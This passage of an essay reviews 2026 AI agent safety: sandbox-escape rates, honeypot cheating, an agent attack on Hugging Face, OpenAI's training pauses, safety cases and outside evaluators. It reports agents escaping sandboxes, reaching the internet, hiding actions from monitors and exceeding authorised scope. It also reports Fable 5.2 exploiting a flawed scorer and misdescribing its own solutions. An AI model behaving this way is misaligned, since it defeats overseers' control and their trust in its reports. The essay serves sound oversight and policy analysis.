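Reward hacking is a good test of whether lessons carry over, because developers have known about it for years and have strong commercial reasons to reduce it. A customer who asks for working code doesn't want code that merely passes the tests.

Anthropic's latest figures are encouraging. Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table shows these shares alongside how often the models recognized that they were being tested.

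| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Recognised a test, with an effect on its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5, released in June, had gone outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, so the rate fell by more than 90% in about five months. Growing recognition of tests is unlikely to explain most of this drop, because the escape rate fell by more than 80% between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 while the rate of test recognition hardly changed. The later models may still respond more cautiously when they recognise a test, as Fable 5.2 did in the honeypot. Even a rate of 3.1% means going outside the sandbox in about 56 scenarios.

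Other evidence is less reassuring. On peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of those Fable 5.2 runs, which at first looked like grader mistakes, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scorer in an ordinary programming task. The researcher's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scorers about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it has mainly improved at avoiding recognisable traps.

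Developers have probably learned how to reduce the most blatant cheating, but it's harder to tell whether they have made models more honest in general. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the lessons of 2025. OpenAI, at least, had not fully applied them by the summer of 2026, when it was still rewarding models that gained unauthorised control of their test machines. Its September guidelines recommend screening training tasks for flaws, never rewarding a hack, and penalising models that try one.

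### What should come before each increase

If a clean record isn't enough, developers need another basis for giving agents more autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", which would set the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it never exceeds that level. An outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

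A certificate would lapse for much the same reasons as the statistical bound. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a tool for changing a database, or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, though a minor change might need only a quick review. But the certificate would show how much the agent involves its user, not whether the agent is safe, since an agent that always asks before paying could still ask to pay a fraudster.

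A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

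Shah and colleagues describe two arguments that could be used in a safety case about misuse. The first is that the system can't do the harm, and the second is that it can, but its safeguards have survived determined attacks. Both arguments can also be applied to autonomy. OpenAI used the first when it justified WebGPT's web access by the model's weakness. That argument becomes less convincing as models become more capable, whatever the agent's record, and OpenAI can't make it about Astra's hacking skills. The second argument is harder to make, because researchers can measure how difficult an attack was for their own testers but can't yet convert this into an overall level of risk.

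For misaligned agents, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They concern "subversion", which means undermining the methods that align and control the model or its successors:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency toward it
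- the model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt

The claim about internal use is that the record is clean. The other three claims are reasons to treat that record as evidence, and the company whose agent may have been waiting did not have them.

Outsiders would have to check these claims, since a developer that wants to release a model is a poor judge of its own argument. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluations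 and would benefit from this, but it is right about the timing, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved in the attack.

Developers also need to be able to take autonomy away. Zheng and colleagues designed their framework for ExxonMobil so that the company can lower an agent's permissions without reassessing its capabilities. They expect most agents to stay at the lowest three of the five permission levels. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion article by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes similar levels for US government agencies. An agent would start by only reading and advising, then take reversible actions in a confined setting. Before it could act on live systems or send messages without review, the agency would need an independent evaluation, a fast way to cancel the agent's credentials, and a tested plan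 for emergencies.

OpenAI disclosed in November that its "Control Room" can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to FedScoop. If these were spread evenly over three days, the agents would have taken only two or three more actions in 35 seconds. But OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack, and its staff had advised continuing the test after an alert in June. Being able to stop agents quickly helps only if someone has both the evidence and the authority to give the order. OpenAI's September guidelines would remove some of this dependence on people, because the monitoring system would pause a run automatically while alerting whoever is on call.

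### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI stopped training some of its best models twice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused again for 11 days after an agent in training reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer.

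During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training systems off from the live internet. It reported finding no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that agents could exploit with some effort.

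These pauses show that a company under heavy competition can stop. But OpenAI also decided by itself when to start again. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

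OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of refusing to take the next step. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The earlier Astra had done well in OpenAI's behaviour tests, but OpenAI did not treat that as sufficient evidence about 6.1.

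On the same day as that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity not found in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to a decision to let customers' agents work without approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes further by describing protections for research, internal use and public release. The company expects its process for safety cases to slow releases.

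Two days before that, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess its four claims.

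Apollo can publish what it finds. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request cuts just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are fairly good, but as Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of access equal to an employee's. OpenAI is giving the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. As far as the published terms show, none of the agreements lets an evaluator block a release.

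In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may put a less careful one in front. But a condition that applies only to the leader gives no protection when several companies are close together, which is when they are most tempted to skip a step.

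Anthropic changes its assessments when the record gets worse. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in its hacking tests had made it less certain. It released the model the same day. Outsiders also dispute how Anthropic applies its thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 remains below one of its autonomy thresholds.

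Rules like these depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that the companies' culture needs as much attention as specific rules and laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that anyone determined to get around a rule will succeed. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, had said in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

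As of early December, the most recent proposal was OpenAI's. On 30 November, the company called on leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence until confidence in safety improves. OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose control of it. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough, which is harder with Astra because its reasoning is less readable. OpenAI suggests tracking progress toward the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

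OpenAI's proposal is close to what advocates of safety cases want, but the company has only asked its competitors to agree to it. The thresholds also concern capability rather than autonomy. A company could let a million customers' agents stop asking for approval without crossing any threshold, because the model itself would be unchanged.
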